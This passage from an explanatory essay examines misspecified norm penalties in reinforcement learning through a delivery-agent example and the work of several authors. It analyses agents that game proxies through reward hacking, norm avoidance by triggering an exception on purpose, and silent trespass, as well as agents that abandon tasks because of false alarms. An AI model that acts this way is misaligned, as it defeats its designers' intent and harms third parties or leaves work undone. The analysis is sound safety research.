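A false prohibition is the opposite mistake. Suppose the test flags the lawful route as well as the yard, perhaps because it treats every private road as a private yard. Both routes carry the same penalty, so the yard keeps its advantage of 1. The agent prefers the yard to abandoning the parcel until w reaches 15.

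| Weight w | Choice if the norm is omitted | Regret | Choice if both routes are flagged | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yard | 1 | Yard | 1 |
| 5 | Yard | 4 | Yard | 4 |
| 10 | Yard | 9 | Yard | 9 |
| 20 | Yard | 19 | Abandon | 14 |
| 100 | Yard | 99 | Abandon | 14 |

At low weights, a false prohibition has the same effect as no norm. At high weights, it stops the agent from working, which limits the loss to the value of the task. The bound is w in every row, so it is close to the regret except when the agent abandons the parcel.

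Real tests often make mistakes only some of the time. Suppose the test flags a yard crossing with probability q and a lawful delivery with probability p. The lawful route then has the highest proxy return when

1/(q − p) < w < 14/p.

Below this range the penalty is too weak to offset the yard's advantage, and above it the expected penalty from false alarms outweighs the reward for any delivery. If q is 0.9 and p is 0.1, any weight between 1.25 and 140 works. If p is 0.5, the weight must lie between 10 and 28 when q is 0.6, and no weight works when q is 0.52.

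### A penalty of the wrong size

Now suppose the test is perfect but the proxy uses a weight v instead of w. Let B(π) be the share of breaches in a policy's visit counts. The same three-line argument shows that the regret is at most

(w − v) [B(π̂) − B(π*)].

The bound is zero whenever the trained and intended policies breach the norm equally often. This happens with Proxy B, which sets the penalty at 3 instead of 5, because neither policy crosses the yard. With a penalty of 0.5, which is below the deterrence threshold of 1, the trained agent crosses, so the bound is 4.5 and the regret is 4.

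Choosing a huge weight for safety works only if the intended policy never breaks the norm by accident. Suppose the lawful route carries a 2 per cent risk of straying onto private land. At the intended weight of 5, the expected penalty is 0.1, and the route is still clearly the best option. Above a weight of 700, the expected penalty exceeds 14, so the agent abandons the parcel, and the regret is 13.9.

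### Obligations that arise after a breach

Changing a penalty's weight can't fix it if its structure is wrong. Neufeld describes this problem for contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply only when an agent has broken another norm. For example, a driver must not damage a parked car, but one who does must leave a note.

In Neufeld's abstract case, the agent must take action a, and if it doesn't, it must take action b. A third action, c, is also available. The designers want the agent to prefer b to c, but the logic gives both the same penalty, for two reasons:

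1. The theorem prover receives the facts about the current state but not the action under test. It therefore can't conclude that the agent has failed to take a, and the obligation to take b never comes into force. Adding the action to the facts fixes this.
2. The prover also has rules stating that the agent can take only one action at a time. Given the obligation to take a, these rules imply that both b and c are forbidden. They allow no exceptions, so they override the obligation to take b.

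Suppose the delivery agent has an urgent parcel and could cross the yard with or without telling the owner. The designers intend a penalty of 5 for crossing and a further 3 for not telling the owner, but the proxy's penalty is 5 in both cases.

| Option | Task reward | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the lawful route | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Cross and tell the owner | 10.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Cross and keep quiet | 11 | 3 | 6 |

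The agent crosses and doesn't tell the owner, which gives a regret of 2.5. If silence counts as a missed breach of a separate norm with a weight of 3, the bound is 3. Raising the common penalty above 7 makes the agent take the lawful route, which reduces the regret to 1.5. No common penalty makes the agent cross and tell the owner, because staying silent always leaves it 0.5 better off.

Neufeld suggests grading penalties by how much of the normative system an act violates, but leaves open whether an agent could learn to handle such cases without a supervisor. A related problem is that when norms conflict, an act that the stronger norm requires counts as fully compliant even if the weaker one forbids it. This is reasonable for a parent who speeds to get a dying child to hospital, but less so for an agent whose earlier choices caused the conflict, since the agent then has no incentive to avoid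 such conflicts.

A penalty on total cost can also fail to capture a norm's requirements about timing. *The Weakest Link* (2026) gives a counterexample in which the average cost so far must never exceed 1. One two-step sequence has a cost of 1 at each step and earns a reward of 1. Another has a cost of 2 and then 0, and earns slightly more. The constraint allows the first sequence and forbids the second. Both have a total cost of 2, so a penalty on the total favours the forbidden sequence at any weight.

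### Exceptions that an agent can trigger

Exceptions create another opportunity for error. Alcaraz calls it norm avoidance when an agent follows the letter of a norm but defeats its purpose, for instance by deliberately triggering an exception. Among humans, dog adoptions rose during COVID-19 lockdowns, partly because owners were allowed out to walk their dogs. In a version of Pac-Man, the agent must not eat ghosts, except for an orange ghost next to it, which it may eat in self-defence. Eating ghosts earns points, so the agent has a reason to seek out orange ghosts.

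The delivery agent could do something similar if its norms allowed it to cross the yard whenever the lawful route was blocked. Suppose it can block the route itself, which reduces its return by 0.5. Blocking the route and then crossing earns 4.5 under the proxy, more than the 4 for a lawful delivery. If the designers still regard this as trespassing, the plan's true return is −0.5 and the regret is 4.5.

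Alcaraz treats norm avoidance and reward hacking as separate phenomena that can occur together. The distinction matters little in the bound above, because an exception the agent engineered counts as a missed breach if the intended norm still applies.

Under the simplest of Alcaraz's proposed remedies, the agent first minimizes violations, then minimizes acts against norms that it has itself suspended, and only then maximizes reward. The agent counts as responsible for suspending a norm if another available action would have made the suspension less likely. An agent that finds the lawful route already blocked may therefore still use the exception. The remedy requires a second signal that records when an exception is in force, and an error in that signal would cause further missed breaches or false alarms.

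### What the general theorems imply

Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that almost every misstated penalty is hackable, including the penalties of 3 and 10, which cause no regret after full training. Harm requires an undetected breach that increases reward, a false alarm on the intended behaviour, or a weight on the wrong side of a threshold.

A bound based on the distance between rewards would cover all policies, but the designer must know the size of the error to use it. Proxy A is 19.5 degrees from the true reward if the intended penalty is 5, 63 degrees if it is 15, and 116 degrees if it is 100. A designer who has forgotten the norm can't supply the angle. The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues has the same limitation.

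A yes-or-no test limits the error at each step to w, which rules out the unbounded errors behind catastrophic Goodhart. If the KL divergence between the visit counts of the trained and reference policies is at most K, then by Pinsker's inequality the share of missed breaches can rise by at most √(K/2). With w = 5 and K = 0.02, missed breaches can therefore lower the average true reward by at most 0.5 more than they did under the reference policy.

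The total can still be large over a long period. When w = 5 and γ = 0.99, an agent that commits a missed breach at every step accumulates a discounted penalty of 500. The limit also assumes that every breach is equally serious. If one trespass tramples some grass and another causes a fatal accident, a fixed w measures the harm incorrectly, and the actual harm from missed breaches may have a heavy tail.

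### Tests learned from data

A test learned from past deliveries has the same weakness as a reward learned from them. If yard crossings are rare in the data, the test can miss them all and still be very accurate.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) identifies the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for learning scores from pairwise comparisons, as another source of missed breaches. If the true costs have a heavy tail, the model may learn a symmetric distribution whose average is too low. The learned cost can then fall within the safety threshold while the true cost exceeds it. The paper adds a "dead zone" to the model, proves that this encourages a heavier tail, and reports better agreement with the true safety requirements in experiments.

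Examples of unsafe behaviour are often scarce because collecting them can be dangerous. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) presents a method that aims to learn constraints without such examples. In four simulated environments, its violation scores were 43 to 76 per cent lower than those of an earlier method, ICSDICE, with comparable success at reaching the goal. Some violations remained in every environment, with scores from 0.042 to 0.093.

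*Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) reports that false alarms were the main problem. In one experiment, a planner had to reach a goal while avoiding a forbidden disk and staying within a square boundary, using estimates of its distance from each. It did as well with estimates from a network trained on the whole area as with exact distances. When the network was trained on only half the area, or when random noise distorted the distances, the planner stopped short of the goal to avoid unsafe regions that didn't exist.

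An error in the planner's model of its own motion had the opposite effect. With exact distances but an 80 per cent error in speed, it planned a safe path but then cut across the disk. A correct norm can therefore fail to protect anyone if the agent mispredicts the results of its actions. The experiment used only five random seeds and one simple environment, so it doesn't show that errors in distance always lead to caution.

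### Penalties, constraints and strict priority

Designers can also replace the penalty with a constraint or give the norm strict priority over the task, as in the lexicographic method. A hard constraint forbids flagged acts altogether and leads to the same choices as strict priority whenever some policy avoids every flagged act. If no policy does, the hard constraint has no solution, while strict priority still yields the policy with the fewest flagged acts.

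The table compares them with a penalty when the true weight is 5. Each entry gives the agent's choice and its regret. The penalty is also 5, except in the row that lists a different value.

| Situation | Penalty | Hard constraint or strict priority |
|---|---|---|
| The norm is missing | Yard, 4 | Yard, 4 |
| The test always flags the lawful route too | Yard, 4 | Abandon, 14 |
| The test flags 1% of lawful deliveries | Lawful route, 0 | Abandon, 14 |
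| The penalty is 0.5 | Yard, 4 | Lawful route, 0 |
| The lawful route is closed | Yard, 0 | Abandon, 10 |
| Urgent parcel, same flag for both crossings | Cross quietly, 2.5 | Lawful route, 1.5 |

No method helps if the norm is missing. Constraints and strict priority remove the risk of setting the weight too low, but they make false alarms much more harmful. With a penalty of weight w, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent adds at most 0.01w of regret. Under strict priority, any false-alarm rate above zero can make the agent give up the whole task.

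A constraint with a budget is less rigid, but the budget can be wrong too. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) bounds how much the best achievable return changes when the budgets shift. The bound is proportional to the shift and to a Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much return each extra unit of budget adds. For the delivery agent, the multiplier is 1. If the designers intend no crossings but set a budget of 10 per cent, the task return rises by 0.1, while the true return falls by 0.4. The multiplier therefore measures the incentive to use the extra budget, but not the harm from using it.

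Many algorithms enforce a budget by adjusting a penalty weight during training. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026) tests this approach for controlling heating and air conditioning. Its algorithm raises the weight while average violations exceed a threshold, so it limits violations on average rather than at each step. The paper compares this algorithm with a fixed penalty and with projection, which replaces each proposed action with one that a model predicts will meet the requirement.

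Automatically adjusting a norm's weight can increase the harm from misstating the norm. If the test flags both delivery routes, an agent with a weight of 5 crosses the yard and triggers a flag every time. The algorithm then raises the weight, and once the weight passes 15, the agent abandons every parcel. If the norm is missing, the measured violation rate is zero, so the training record shows full compliance and the algorithm lowers the weight to zero.

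The shape of the penalty for exceeding a budget also matters. According to *CSPO* (2026), smooth penalties such as quadratic ones typically match a constraint exactly only as their weight tends to infinity, while some penalties with a sharp corner can match it at a finite weight. For example, suppose the delivery agent has a budget of zero crossings and receives a penalty of ρx² for crossing a share x of the time. Its best choice is x = 1/(2ρ), which is 10 per cent for ρ = 5 and stays above zero for any finite ρ. With a penalty of 5x, its best choice is not to cross at all.

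Some constraints have no equivalent penalty. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that the best policy under a constraint may have to be random, whereas every reward has a deterministic optimal policy. If the company tolerates crossings on 10 per cent of deliveries, the best policy crosses that often. A penalty of exactly 1 makes this policy optimal, but it also makes crossing every time optimal.

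Lindner and colleagues also prove that there may be no single penalty that works for two tasks with the same constraint. For an ordinary parcel, the penalty that makes a 10 per cent crossing rate optimal is 1. For the urgent parcel it is 7, the difference between crossing quietly and taking the lawful route. Copying a penalty from one task to the other would therefore lead to too many crossings or too few.

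Their own method learns from demonstrations that satisfy the constraint, without knowing the demonstrators' rewards. It permits only policies whose visit counts are weighted averages of those in the demonstrations. These policies are always safe because the constraint is linear in the visit counts. The method therefore never permits an unsafe policy, but it may reject many safe ones. No larger set of policies is certain to be safe without further assumptions. The regret tends to zero as the number of demonstrations grows, provided they are optimal or nearly optimal for sufficiently varied rewards. The guarantee still depends on the demonstrators having obeyed the intended norm.

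A constraint can directly bound the true reward when the cost signal measures exactly what the proxy leaves out. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) derives an identity that turns a hard cap on the cost into a bound on true performance, in an environment with a deliberate gap between the proxy and true rewards. In the delivery example, a cap of d on the share of yard crossings guarantees a true return of at least the task return minus wd. If the cost signal misses some crossings, the true return can fall below this bound by as much as w times the share of missed crossings.

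### Whether regret measures harm

Regret compares the agent with the best policy, so high regret can mean either that the agent did damage or only that it could have done more good. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) criticize much of the theory for this reason in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They also reject comparisons with the worst possible policy, because the usual concern is an agent that is indifferent to human wishes, not one that tries to defeat them.

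They propose two other reference points. The baseline value, V∅, is the expected true return if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value, V⊥, is the expected true return of a sequence of states that has nothing to do with human preferences. Formally, the sequence is independent of the true reward and comes from the simplest possible distribution, meaning the one with the shortest computer program. A performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

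V ≤ η V⊥ + (1 − η) V∅.

At η = 0, the outcome is no better than if there were no agent. At η = 1, the agent has undone everything that makes the present world and its likely future better than an arbitrary one. A robot that knocks over a vase does worse than no agent, but only by a tiny fraction of the distance between η = 0 and η = 1.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the idea with Minecraft, a game in which players build structures out of blocks. If a player has spent a long time building a city, a random arrangement of blocks would almost certainly contain none of it. Losing the city would be a catastrophe for the player, but far better than the worst case, a city designed to be as hateful to the player as possible. In a smaller grid example, the baseline value is about 7.8, of which about 4.1 comes from the good state people have already reached and 3.7 from the improvements they would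 go on to make. The orthogonal value is 0, so any performance of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic.

Suppose human couriers already deliver every parcel lawfully, so the baseline for the delivery task is 4, and suppose the orthogonal value is −96. The table shows the effect of omitting the norm for three intended weights.

| Intended weight w | True return | Regret as a share of the range | Largest η |
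|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 29% | 0.04 |
| 15 | −10 | 100% | 0.14 |
| 100 | −95 | 100% | 0.99 |

Regret as a share of the range reaches 100 per cent at a weight of 15, because crossing the yard is then as bad as the worst alternative. It is still 100 per cent at a weight of 100, although the harm is much greater. The new measure distinguishes these cases, but its result depends on the baseline. If nobody delivered the parcels before, the baseline is −10, and the agent that trespasses at a weight of 5 counts as an improvement.

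The definition is hard to apply outside simple examples. The simplest distribution depends on the programming language, and Marklund and colleagues have only an informal argument that the choice among common languages doesn't matter. The definition also averages over outcomes, so it can miss a small chance of a very large loss. Suppose an agent has a 99 per cent chance of raising the return from 4 to 6 and a 1 per cent chance of lowering it to −96. Its expected return is 4.98, so the definition doesn't count it as catastrophic for any η.

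### Whether a breach has a price

Both regret and the new measure assume a true reward that combines breaches with task gains. If w is finite, a large enough gain can justify a breach. In the urgent delivery, for instance, the best policy under the true reward is to trespass and tell the owner.

There are good reasons to allow such trades. Few people would want a speed limit to prevent a parent from getting a dying child to hospital. Almost any useful activity also carries some risk of an accidental breach, so an agent that accepted no trades might do nothing. Designers who let the delivery agent use a route with a 2 per cent risk of trespassing have accepted some trade between breaches and deliveries, even if they never chose a number for w.

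On the other hand, if a prohibition has only a finite weight, a machine can break it whenever the gain is large enough. The company and its customer gain from the crossing, while the harm falls on the yard's owner, who never agreed to it. Alcaraz gives another reason to hold machines to a stricter standard. People may have a right to use a loophole, such as adopting a dog in order to go outside, but artificial agents have no rights and should behave ideally, not just permissibly.

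Designers who reject any exchange rate can still use the two parts of the bound separately. If an agent never commits a flagged act, its intended breaches are its missed breaches, so MB(π̂) measures the harm to others without w. If the intended policy involves no breaches and no false alarms, the agent can follow it too, and so can do at least as well on the task. Any loss of task return must therefore come from false alarms. The designers can then set a limit on missed breaches and decide separately how much lost work they will accept to meet it.
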